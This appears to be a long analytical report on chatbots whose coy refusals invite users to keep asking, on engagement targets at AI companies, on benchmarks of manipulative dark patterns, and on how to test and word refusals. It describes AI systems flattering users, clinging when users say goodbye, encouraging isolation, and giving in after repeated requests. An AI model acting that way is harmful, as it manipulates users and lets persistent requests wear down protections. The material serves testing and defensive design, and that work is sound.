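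Internal documents and employee accounts show that some companies set engagement targets. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This shows that the safer model came under commercial pressure within about two months of its release, but not that OpenAI planned to weaken any protection.

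The evidence about xAI is more direct. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok. Over the same period, xAI relaxed its limits on sexual material, according to former employees. The account of the meetings comes from two unnamed people, and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions. The reporters also verified another companion instruction meant to keep users talking: "if the convo stalls, toss in a fun question or a random story".

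### Whether weak refusals pay in the long run

A good commercial argument against weak refusals is that people who feel manipulated may leave, and even a small increase in departures can cancel the gain in messages. In the illustrative example, the coy refusal produces about three extra messages. If the typical user would otherwise send 1,000 more messages before quitting, an added 0.3 percent chance of quitting now cancels that gain.

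OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and that people who get real help will choose to subscribe for the long term. It also says the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. That is a better measure than minutes spent, but people return to things for reasons other than usefulness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but a company that judged its product by return rate would count these people as successes.

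The commercial argument runs into difficulty because companies can detect extra attempts much more easily than lost users. An A/B test would need only a few dozen refused conversations in each group to detect three extra attempts per conversation. If 5 percent of users would leave anyway, reliably detecting a rise to 5.3 percent would take about 85,000 refused users in each group. Chai's retention tests used groups of at least 10,000.

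The most effective tactics may not drive users away either. In the farewell experiments, clinging replies made people want to leave the app, but hinting at one more thing did not. Public scandal can even bring people in. Siddiqui and colleagues report that Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January 2026 than in the same days of December, during the outcry over its sexualised images. Curiosity and free publicity may explain some of the increase, and more downloads don't show that people stayed.

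Legal costs are harder to dismiss. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company's user safety, data practices and child protection as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Eight states then sued in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports the states' claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to build trust, then abused that trust. It adds that similar consumer protection claims had won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and was working on more.

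Costs on that scale could outweigh the value of many extra messages, but they arrive too late to affect the choice between two versions of a refusal. The eight suits came almost 18 months after the GPT-4o update, while Meta's A/B tests lasted seven days.

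## How to test a chatbot for these patterns

A test for weak refusals has to continue after the first "no" to show whether users ask again, whether the chatbot eventually gives in, and how easily people can leave. Most published tests stop too early, scoring only what a model writes in response to one message or in a short conversation. These benchmarks don't measure retry rates, but testers can still borrow a lot from them.

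### What the published benchmarks measure

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was an early benchmark for dark patterns in language models. The researchers wrote sample prompts to provoke six kinds of behaviour and had language models produce more, for a total of 660. They sent each prompt once to each of 14 models, and three LLM judges scored the 9,240 replies.

| Category | What the judges looked for | Average | Lowest | Highest |
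|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rewording it | 79% | 52% (GPT-4o) | 94% (two Gemini 1.5 models) |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 41% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 97% (Llama 3 70B) |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation, criminal advice and the like | 55% | 15% (Claude 3 Opus) | 86% (Mistral 7B) |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person | 35% | 1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 76% (Mixtral 8x7B) |
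| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1% (Mistral 7B) | 64% (GPT-4) |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to agree with the user | 13% | 1% (Claude 3 Opus) | 32% (Mistral 7B) |

The overall average was 48 percent, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These figures measure how models respond to provocation, not how often users encounter dark patterns. The category names can also mislead. "User retention" is about friendship, so a chatbot that never tries to stop users from leaving could still score badly.

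"Harmful generation" comes closest to testing refusals, but the researchers asked only once and set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. A temperature of zero makes the results easier to repeat, but it hides the chance that a second try succeeds after the first fails.

All 14 models that DarkBench tested are now old. Researchers have tested newer models with other benchmarks, but those use different prompts and scoring, so the scores don't show whether models have improved since DarkBench.

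Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) focused on companionship in *INTIMA*. They drew 31 kinds of behaviour from Reddit posts about AI companions and used language models to write 368 user messages, such as one telling the chatbot that it alone understands the user. They tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and all four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries. Some replies did both. For example, o3-mini told a user that it was "always ready to listen" but also that they deserved support from the people around them.

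HumaneBench, from a Silicon Valley collective called Building Humane Technology, shows how much the system prompt matters. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts, on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment, put to 15 models. Many scored better when told to prioritise humane principles, but most became harmful when told to disregard them. ForkLog reports that 67 percent became harmful and names four that held up: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. That percentage is ten of the 15 models, so one is unaccounted for. Bellan (2025), in *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*, reports that nearly all the models encouraged more interaction even without a hostile instruction. Because instructions can change the results, a good score for a bare model may mean little once a company has told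 it to play an affectionate character.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the newer tests, with 48,540 conversations of up to six turns across ten recent models. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, either a teenager or an adult, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the model had shown a particular good or bad behaviour. The models showed the good behaviours 69 percent of the time but avoided the bad ones only 53 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra avoided the bad behaviours most often (68 percent) and DeepSeek V4 Flash least often (30 percent).

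Only 1.7 percent of conversations passed the test for not soliciting further interaction, compared with 13 percent for avoiding pet names and 37 percent for avoiding excessive flattery. The study covered three scenarios, two age groups and ten models for each behaviour, so 1.7 percent is one conversation in 60. The criterion is also broad, so an ordinary offer of more help might fail it. When nearly every conversation fails, it is worth checking the criterion before concluding that the models are at fault. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend this for another set of criteria, on intruding into users' planning, where the pass rate was zero.

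None of these benchmarks covers buttons, paywalls, streaks or notifications. ImpactBench tested models directly, without the personas, memory and filters that a finished app may add. Its simulated users also had instructions to persist, so the number of times they asked again is not evidence of how real people behave.

### Why one reply is not enough

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

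Other researchers have found that safety declines within a few turns. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Harder questions in later turns may explain part of the fall, but a test that stopped after one reply would have recorded only the first score. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) examines how boundaries weaken in conversations about mental health. It looks for failures such as promising that something carries no risk and hinting at an exclusive relationship.

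Scoring only the last reply, or even the first and last, can miss a failure, because a chatbot can fail in the middle of a conversation and then recover. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help deciding on a job offer. Terra began with a balanced comparison, but when the user became frustrated, it wrote "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, Terra admitted overstating its certainty and went back to discussing the trade-offs.

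Even a test that covers every reply can mislead if it reports the share of messages that complied with policy but not the share of conversations without a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports only the share of messages for its tests with simulated users, who responded to what the model wrote. On emotional reliance, 96.3 percent of messages complied. If a conversation contained 20 replies, each with an independent 3.7 percent chance of a violation, 53 percent of conversations would include at least one. Violations probably cluster in fewer conversations than that, but readers can't tell how many from the share of messages that complied.

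OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by a further 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and 16 percent for harm to others. These figures probably come from different tests, since a score above 95 percent can't rise by half. The second announcement gives no starting rates, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request.

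Even one long conversation may be too short to test for these patterns. OpenAI notes that warning signs can be spread across separate chats, each of which looks harmless alone. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicides by people who had used companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months. These reports don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, but they describe use that a six-turn test can't reproduce.

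### What users notice and whom they blame

People often miss the friendlier kinds of manipulation, so asking users to report bad replies is an unreliable substitute for running long conversations, even though it would take much less work. Shi and colleagues showed each of their 34 interviewees 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one in random order. They asked whether anything felt manipulative, without telling the interviewees that one reply in each pair was meant to be.

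Thirty-one participants noticed when a chatbot became sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 noticed when one slipped product recommendations into sleep advice. Only 19 noticed padding (long answers or unnecessary follow-up questions), and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Participants tended to notice replies that broke a clear norm or got in their way, and to overlook ones that seemed like ordinary politeness. None of the scenarios involved a refusal, but many people would probably overlook a coy one too, because it is friendly.

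People may notice even less in daily use, when they have no neutral reply for comparison. The participants were all under 30 and used chatbots regularly, so the results may not apply to other groups. The paper reports that participants recognised 83 percent of the manipulative replies overall, but it also gives an average of about 7.5 out of 11, which is 68 percent. The interviewer defined the pattern for anyone who had noticed nothing manipulative, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only after hearing the definition.

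Recognising manipulation doesn't necessarily protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which users who identified a manipulative design still reported that it influenced them.

Participants also disagreed about who was responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot gave academic references that seemed to be invented, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user in the flattery scenario. People who blame themselves, or who think chatbots are simply like that, have little reason to complain to the company, so a low number of complaints doesn't show that its chatbot's refusals are fine.

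### Choose a protection and write matched scenarios

Suppose a dating app has a chatbot that helps people write to their matches. It can read the matches' account details, but it mustn't reveal a match's surname unless the match has chosen to share it. The company wants to make the chatbot more playful and needs to know whether it will still follow this rule.

The tester should start with one protection and write down what would count as a failure. Here, a failure is any reply that lets the user work out a surname the match hasn't shared. If the tester combined several protections into one score, a good average could hide a protection that often fails.

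The next step is to write scenarios that both versions of the chatbot will face. The requests and the users should be the same, so that only the manner of refusing differs:

- **Plain:** "I can't share her surname. She can add it to her profile if she wants to, or you could ask her."
- **Playful:** "Ooh, somebody's keen! My lips are sealed, for now. How persuasive can you be?"

Users in the scenarios should have different reasons for asking, including sympathetic ones, such as wanting to look up a stranger before meeting them. The scenarios should also include similar requests that the chatbot ought to answer, such as how to ask a match for her surname. Otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

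ImpactBench has a good way to keep conversations comparable without scripting every word. At certain turns the simulated user has a fixed aim, such as mentioning a deadline, but words the message to suit the chatbot's last reply. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues repeated a sample of conversations, the runs differed on 6 percent of the planned points when the simulated user had these fixed aims and 19 percent when it didn't.

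Simulated users should also vary in persistence. Some should accept the first refusal, some should ask twice, and others should ask five or ten times. All of them should eventually say goodbye. They only need to repeat the request in ordinary words, because the test is about persistent users, not expert attackers.

### Run whole conversations on realistic accounts

The tester should run these conversations in the finished app, on both the phone and the website, with free and paid accounts. Some accounts should be new, and others should have weeks of history and saved memories. Long conversations are essential because Grok's Good Rudi character lost its limits only after extended chats.

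The matches should be invented people with unusual surnames. A failure then exposes no real person, and a program can search every reply for the surnames. People still need to read a sample of the replies, because a chatbot could identify someone without writing the surname in full.

Testers should record the screen as well as the text. They can then check whether an offer to subscribe follows a refusal, and whether leaving is as easy as sending another message. They should also leave each account idle for at least a day to see which notifications arrive.

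Simulated users can show whether the chatbot gives in on the fifth try, but not how many people would try five times, because their instructions determine how often they ask. To measure the retry rate, the company would need to assign the two versions to real users at random. It should put the same filter behind both versions to hold back any reply containing a protected surname and record that conversation as a failure. Without the filter, testing the joke would put real people's privacy at risk.

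### Label the replies and compute the rates

Labelers first record whether the chatbot gave away the surname, regardless of what it said it was doing. If it didn't, they can label its wording with the codes for refusals that invite another try. They should also label the user's next message as repeating the request, raising something else, complaining or saying goodbye. Two people should label a sample independently. An LLM judge can label the rest if its labels for that sample match theirs closely enough.

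These labels and the app's timestamps give the retry rate, the session failure rate and the time to exit. For the retry rate, the tester should count only the first refusal each person receives, so that a few persistent users don't dominate the rate. Time to exit runs from a user's first goodbye, or first tap on the exit button, to the end of the conversation. The median time is better than the average, which a few very long stays can distort.

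To detect a rise in the retry rate from 20 to 30 percent, the company needs about 290 refusals per version. This allows a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists and gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

In this case n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20 to 25 percent, requires about 1,090. The refusals should go to different people, because 290 refusals to the same 30 users would provide much less information.

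Rare failures are harder to rule out. If the true session failure rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 conversations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a test of that size with no failures can't exclude a rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, an app that refuses such requests in 50,000 conversations a month would reveal 500 surnames. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

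### Compare the versions

Suppose the live test produces the results below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Measure | Plain | Playful |
|---|---|---|
| People who received a refusal | 300 | 300 |
| Retry rate | 20% (60 people) | 32% (96 people) |
| Session failure rate | 1% (3 conversations) | 3% (9 conversations) |
| People who said goodbye | 75 | 75 |
| Median time to exit | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
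| Still in the chat a minute after saying goodbye | 5% (4 people) | 20% (15 people) |

The playful version clearly leads more people to ask again, by 12 points, with a margin of error from about 5 to 19. The evidence on failures is weaker, because the difference between three and nine could be chance. Reliably detecting a rise from 1 to 3 percent would take about 770 conversations per version. Until then, the company shouldn't treat the two versions as equally safe, because people who ask more often have more chances to get past a refusal.

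The comparison doesn't show whether the joke or the invitation caused the extra attempts. A third version could keep the joke but make the refusal final: "Nice try, Romeo, but her surname is hers to share, and charm won't change my answer." If its retry rate is close to 20 percent, the invitation probably caused the extra attempts, and the company can keep the playful persona.

The company should report all three measures together because each can look good for a bad reason. If a chatbot reveals the surname on the first request, nobody needs to ask again, and people may leave quickly because they have what they wanted. A rude chatbot may have a low retry rate because people stop using the app.

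### How the test can go wrong

An LLM judge may record a refusal because a reply says "I can't share that", even though the surname appears two lines later. Searching for the invented surnames catches most of these mistakes, but many protections have no single word to search for. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), a judge that labelled replies as fully, partly or not compliant matched human labels 87 percent of the time. The two human annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.45, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the human labels.

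Judges are particularly unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose 1 percent of conversations contain a failure, and the judge correctly labels 95 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest. In 300 conversations, it would flag about 18, and only about three of those would contain a failure. People should therefore read every flagged conversation, and a sample of the others to look for missed failures.

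The choice of judge can also affect comparisons between models. Kran and colleagues found that their Gemini judge scored Gemini models more leniently for brand bias than the other two judges did. ImpactBench has a similar weakness, because its judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second overall. Its verdicts matched the majority of human experts in 83 percent of the cases they reviewed. But when Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the judge three times on the same 240 conversations, its verdict changed at least once on 17.5 percent of them.

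The effect of a model update during the test can easily be mistaken for an effect of the new wording. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with its policy on emotional reliance in 97 percent of difficult test conversations, compared with 50 percent for the previous GPT-5. If a company had tested its plain refusal before that update and its playful one afterwards, the playful one might have looked much safer than it was. Running both versions at the same time avoids this. Testers who don't control the model should alternate between versions, record the date of each conversation and repeat some early scenarios at the end.

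Test accounts may also differ from real ones in ways that are hard to notice. A new account has no history with the character, and a tester who types in complete sentences may get different replies from someone upset at two in the morning. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users more natural but could not be certain they had succeeded. Experts rated 81 percent of the conversations they reviewed as somewhat or very realistic.

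Nearly any chatbot will look weak if the scripted users never give up, and safe if they always accept the first refusal. ImpactBench leans towards overly persistent users, since experts found significant or extreme pressure in 71 percent of the conversations they reviewed. The best solution is to report failures by number of tries. "No failures after one request, 2 percent after three and 9 percent after ten" is much more useful than a single rate, which depends on how persistent the tester made the users.

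### What only the provider can measure

Outside testers can count failures in their own conversations, but only the company that runs the chatbot can see how often its users ask again after a refusal. The company also has the results of its A/B tests, the messages its filters blocked and the exact model version behind each reply. It can use its records to check whether people subscribe soon after being refused, whether a notification brought them back and how long they stay after saying goodbye.

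OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment, and that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80 percent. Outsiders cannot check either number. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small changes in how it detects them can greatly alter the estimates. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

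Internal data can also conflict with scripted test results. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.3 percent for emotional reliance, down from 99.5 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant, although the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, or the online monitoring may have missed some failures, but only OpenAI has the data to find out.

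Companies could share the most important figures without releasing anyone's conversations. For each version of a refusal, they could publish how many people received it, how many asked again, how many succeeded on each try, and how long people took to leave. Without these figures, an outside tester can show that a chatbot complies on the fifth request, but not how many people ask five times.

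## How to write refusals and set engagement features so that protections hold

A refusal should tell the user what the chatbot won't do, why, and what they can do instead. The decision should stay the same however often they ask. The interface should make stopping as easy as continuing, and should never let users earn access to anything a limit blocks.

### One refusal, rewritten

Suppose a fitness app has a chatbot called Coach Max, whose persona is a boisterous trainer. A user with a wedding in three weeks asks for a diet to lose 10 kilos by then. The app doesn't allow crash diets because losing weight that fast can make people ill. Coach Max replies: "Ooh, somebody wants the beast plan! I don't hand that to just anyone. Keep your streak going till Sunday and we'll talk."

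This turns a safety limit into a prize for using the app every day. It would be worst for a user with an eating disorder, who might keep coming back for the plan. Here are three other ways to decline:

| Version | Reply | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | "I can't help with that." | Short, and hard to argue with | The user doesn't know what the problem is |
| Moralising | "Crash diets are irresponsible. You should respect your body instead of chasing quick fixes." | Hints at the danger | Insults the user and never actually says no |
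| Plain and warm | "I won't write a plan to lose 10 kilos in three weeks, because losing weight that fast can make you ill. I can plan meals and workouts to help you feel fit for the wedding." | States the limit, the reason and an alternative | Longer, and gives the user a reason to dispute |

After the curt reply, the user might think Coach Max doesn't help with weddings, or that something broke, and ask again. In the moralising reply, Coach Max scolds someone who only wants to look good in photographs, and could shame someone who is ill.

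The user can answer the plain reply with "My doctor says it's fine," so the chatbot needs a second reply that maintains the refusal: "I can't check that, so I still won't write the plan. If your doctor has recommended losing weight quickly, you could ask them for a diet and for check-ups while you're on it." This sends the user to someone who can judge whether the exception is safe.

Nobody has tested these four replies against one another. Studies of refusal style, such as Zheng and colleagues', show that people like an explained refusal slightly more than a bare one, but they don't show that explaining a refusal stops people from asking again. The main reason to prefer the plain version is what it tells the user.

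OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a similar comparison. In the October 2025 version, a user asks why the chatbot won't help write erotica to read with his wife. The approved reply states the policy and offers help with plot and characters. OpenAI rejects both a bare apology and a lecture about the reasons for the policy. It also rejects a reply that begins "You know… you've made a really good case" and then agrees to write the scene, because users shouldn't be able to talk a model out of a policy.

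The approved reply also includes a statement that the policy may change. Nothing the user types will change it, so the statement isn't an invitation to retry, though some users will probably ask again next month.

### Rules for the wording

**A refusal should name what the chatbot is refusing.** Vague partial answers hide the limit, though people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred them to the other kinds of refusal. OpenAI also treats silent omissions as misleading, unless a developer has marked the instructions behind them as confidential. In one of its examples, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the Sun's distance in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. If Coach Max answered the crash-diet request with "Eat plenty of vegetables!", the user would have the same reason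 to feel misled.

**A refusal should give one true reason**, usually in a single sentence, because every extra argument gives the user something else to contest. If the true reason is confidential, the chatbot should refuse without giving a reason rather than invent one. An invented excuse tends to fail when the user resolves it and asks again, because the chatbot then has to find a new one.

**A refusal should offer an alternative that serves the user's legitimate purpose.** In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The approved reply declines and offers help with appealing the insurer's decision, while a bare refusal counts as a violation. When someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample, the approved reply is just "Sorry, I can't help with that." A short refusal is right when there is no innocent goal to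 help with. If the chatbot does offer an alternative, it should do so once and drop it if the user isn't interested, because repeating the offer would be another way to prolong the conversation.

**A repeated request should get the same decision.** Because replies are partly random, every retry gives the user another chance of success. A company can reduce this risk by storing the refusal outside the model and applying it whenever the user repeats the request. The wording can still vary. On the third request, Coach Max might just say, "It's still no to the three-week diet. Shall we start on Monday's workout?"

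Storing a refusal does harm if the refusal was wrong. The chatbot should reconsider when the user corrects a misunderstanding, for example by explaining that they meant 1 kilo and typed 10 by mistake, but not because the user begs, flatters it or makes a claim it can't check. It also shouldn't treat its own earlier slip as a precedent. OpenAI tells its models not to let their own previous messages affect how they interpret higher-ranking rules.

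**Refusals should never link the refused content to effort, affection or payment.** OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or upselling as a goal, so a user with little money who asks about upgrading should hear that the free plan may be enough. Joshi and colleagues add that companies shouldn't mention a user's bond with a chatbot when promoting a paid upgrade, since the attachment may make people more willing to pay. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a user who noticed this effect and told ChatGPT, "i hate how you frickin seduce me into thinking of resubscribing to ..."

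**The persona's style should be separate from the decision.** In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's chatbot is told to follow a customer's preferences about style but not about substance. The customer's preferences include a thank-you at the end of every message and any shipping discount the customer wants. In the approved reply, the chatbot refuses free shipping and ends with the thank-you. Coach Max can likewise keep the exclamation marks, as long as the user can tell that the answer is no.

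The people who write the persona should write the refusal instructions at the same time. They could add this to Coach Max's system prompt: "When you decline, say what you won't do and why in plain words. Don't tease, hint that the answer may change, or mention streaks, payment or your feelings." They should also rewrite the stock messages that filters send, because a generic error message invites another try as much as a joke does.

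Instructions alone are not reliable enough for an important protection, because other instructions can undo them, as the HumaneBench tests showed. A filter that checks for the forbidden content should back up the instructions.

### Exits, rewards and notifications

The best evidence that a simple change can affect users' behaviour comes from the experiment on goodbyes with the companion Jessie. Most people left after a neutral farewell, but many kept talking when Jessie hinted at one more thing. A chatbot should therefore answer a goodbye with a single farewell that asks no question and promises nothing.

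The same applies when the user has only hinted at leaving. Hiniker and colleagues describe a user who worried about missing a nine o'clock curfew and a companion chatbot that replied, "Nah, just a few more minutes won't hurt." Joshi and colleagues extend the principle to account deletion, which they want companies to make simple, without guilt-inducing prompts or penalties such as barring someone from signing up again with the same email address.

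Teasers at the end of ordinary answers are harder to remove without losing useful offers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser-style phrasing such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The first phrase is nearly always bait, but an honest offer could start with the second. Designers should therefore check whether the answer is complete without its last line, instead of banning particular phrases. The notes don't give figures for how much the teasers fell or whether conversations became shorter.

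Rewards should be things the company would happily give any user, such as a hat for the character. If an app has streaks, users should keep their progress when they take a day off. Otherwise, they would lose it for following the app's own advice to take a break.

Notifications should be off by default for children because they reach a child who has already managed to stop using the chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes Quiet Hours, which parents can set if they have linked their account to their teenager's. Turning notifications off by default would also protect teenagers whose parents never link an account.

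Simulated emotion is more complicated, because many people choose a companion chatbot for it. Joshi and colleagues recommend in their summary that roleplay and simulated emotion be opt-in. Their detailed recommendations are softer, calling for an option without social and emotional layers, "possibly set as the default". The stricter opt-in rule seems right for a general assistant. On a companion app, nearly everyone would opt in during sign-up, so the choice would make little difference.

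On companion apps, separate settings for affection and distress would be more useful than a single switch for all emotion. One person interviewed by Hiniker and colleagues had a companion that kept saying "Don't abandon me" in the middle of cheerful conversations. The user sometimes pressed the button for a new reply, but felt bad because it seemed like ignoring what the companion had said. They wanted the companion's affection without the pleading.

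### Which messages to count

Carefully worded refusals won't last if the company picks whichever version of the chatbot keeps people talking longest. Hiniker and colleagues propose that companies never optimise for engagement or attachment, because doing so will reward clingy behaviour and make it more common. They would still allow a chatbot to encourage attachment to serve a specific goal of the user's, such as more effective therapy.

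OpenAI makes a narrower commitment in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves the company to decide which time is beneficial, but some such distinction is necessary because a good refusal can also lead to more messages. For example, when a teenager tries to get ChatGPT to do an assignment, OpenAI may direct them to a mode that works through the problem step by step, which will usually take longer than copying an answer.

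As a practical compromise, a company comparing two versions of a chatbot could leave repeated requests after a refusal, and anything after a goodbye, out of its message counts. It would still count messages in which the user takes up a real alternative. This would remove most of the apparent advantage of a coy refusal, although coy wording might still affect ratings or return visits.

Hiniker and colleagues also suggest a "hive mind", in which a team of chatbots serves each user so that the user doesn't become attached to any single character. They noticed that users felt less attached to a companion when an update changed its personality, but also found the change frustrating. The idea is untested, and it could weaken refusals if a user can ask the next chatbot after one refuses, so the chatbots would need to share a record of what they have refused.

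### Whether break reminders work

There is little evidence that break reminders get people to stop using chatbots. OpenAI includes them in its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that they will appear more often there and stress that ChatGPT is an AI. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include figures on how many people stop after a reminder. Joshi and colleagues recommend natural breaks in conversation and summaries of how much time people have spent, but they based these on their catalogue of dark patterns and didn't test them on users.

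Reminders could easily fail. People may learn to dismiss them without reading them, as many do with cookie banners, and someone halfway through fixing a spreadsheet may find them annoying. More frequent reminders could make both problems worse.

A company could run an experiment to test whether break reminders get people to leave. Whenever a reminder is due, the app would show it to a randomly chosen half of users and record how many in each group leave within five minutes. If 10 percent would leave anyway, reliably detecting a rise to 15 percent would take about 680 people in each group. The company should also compare total use over the following week, because some people may leave but return ten minutes later.

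The reminder should wait until the chatbot has finished an answer, state how long the user has been chatting, and make the option to stop as prominent as the option to continue. If the reminder makes no difference to total use, the company could instead let users choose a daily limit in advance. That may work better because people would decide before they are absorbed in a conversation, but it would need the same test.

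### When adults want to be teased

Some role-play depends on a character who refuses. An adult playing a detective may want a suspect to sneer, "You'll have to do better than that," rather than explain politely and list alternatives. The user has asked for this challenge, and getting past it harms nobody because the secret is fictional and the app is allowed to reveal it.

Users need to be able to tell the app's own refusals from those of the suspect it is playing. If a user playing the detective asks for working instructions for the murderer's poison, replying "You'll have to do better than that" would invite the user to keep trying to get past a safety rule. The chatbot should step out of the story and say, "Out of character: I won't give real poison instructions. The suspect can still confess to the murder." It can then resume playing the suspect.

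Some users will rightly complain that this spoils the immersion, but it should happen rarely and takes only two sentences. OpenAI similarly distinguishes style from limits. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing, but no persona can override the highest-ranking rules.

Role-play also makes a user's own "no" ambiguous, because the user may be speaking as a character. Apps that allow intense scenes should have a stop button or an agreed word that ends the scene whatever the persona. After that, the character shouldn't plead or sulk, since the user is no longer playing.

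### When the user is in distress

If the person asking Coach Max for a diet says they hate themselves and haven't eaten for days, the chatbot should drop the persona. A joke would be cruel, and a cold refusal could make the person feel rejected when they most need help. OpenAI tells its models to "never change or quit the conversation" when the topic is mental health. Its examples of bad replies include one that starts "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" and another that starts by saying the chatbot isn't a therapist.

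A chatbot can stay in the conversation without supplying what the person asked for. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hates their body asks how to starve without others noticing. In the approved reply, the model responds sympathetically and explains that starvation isn't healthy, but it never says that it won't help. It then asks, "Can I suggest some alternative ways to get to what you want?" This is kind but unclear, because "what you want" could mean starving in secret, which the user has just asked how to do.

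A clearer reply might be: "I won't help you starve yourself or hide it, because it could seriously harm you. It sounds like things are very painful right now. Is there someone you trust who could be with you today?" Clinicians should review wording like this before a company uses it, and the chatbot should also give the contact details for a crisis line if the person may be in danger.

Warmth can keep people talking to a chatbot. In OpenAI's example about suicide, the approved reply ends with "I'm here to listen." Hiniker and colleagues found almost the same words in chat logs and list them under a pattern they call isolating users. Whether the words isolate someone depends on the surrounding text. OpenAI's example first encourages the user to contact someone they trust or a crisis line, while some of the chatbots in the logs also claimed that family or friends wouldn't understand.

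When a user is suicidal, the app should hold back break reminders and show ways to reach a person instead. A pop-up suggesting that the user step away for a while would amount to quitting the conversation, even if every word from the model was caring.

### What the published standards commit companies to

| Standard | What it asks for | Who has to follow it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
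| Recommendations by Joshi and colleagues | "letting interactions end rather than artificially prolonging them" | Nobody | Farewells, buttons and sales prompts |
| Remedies by Hiniker and colleagues | "Never optimize for engagement or attachment metrics" | Nobody | Very little, because the metrics are internal |
| Model Spec by OpenAI | No "proactive flirtation" and no pursuit of "revenue or upsell" | OpenAI's models, as company policy | Replies, but not what training rewarded |
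| Rules for teenagers by OpenAI | Don't "encourage emotional dependence" or imply feelings | ChatGPT, when a user is or seems to be under 18 | Replies on teenagers' test accounts |

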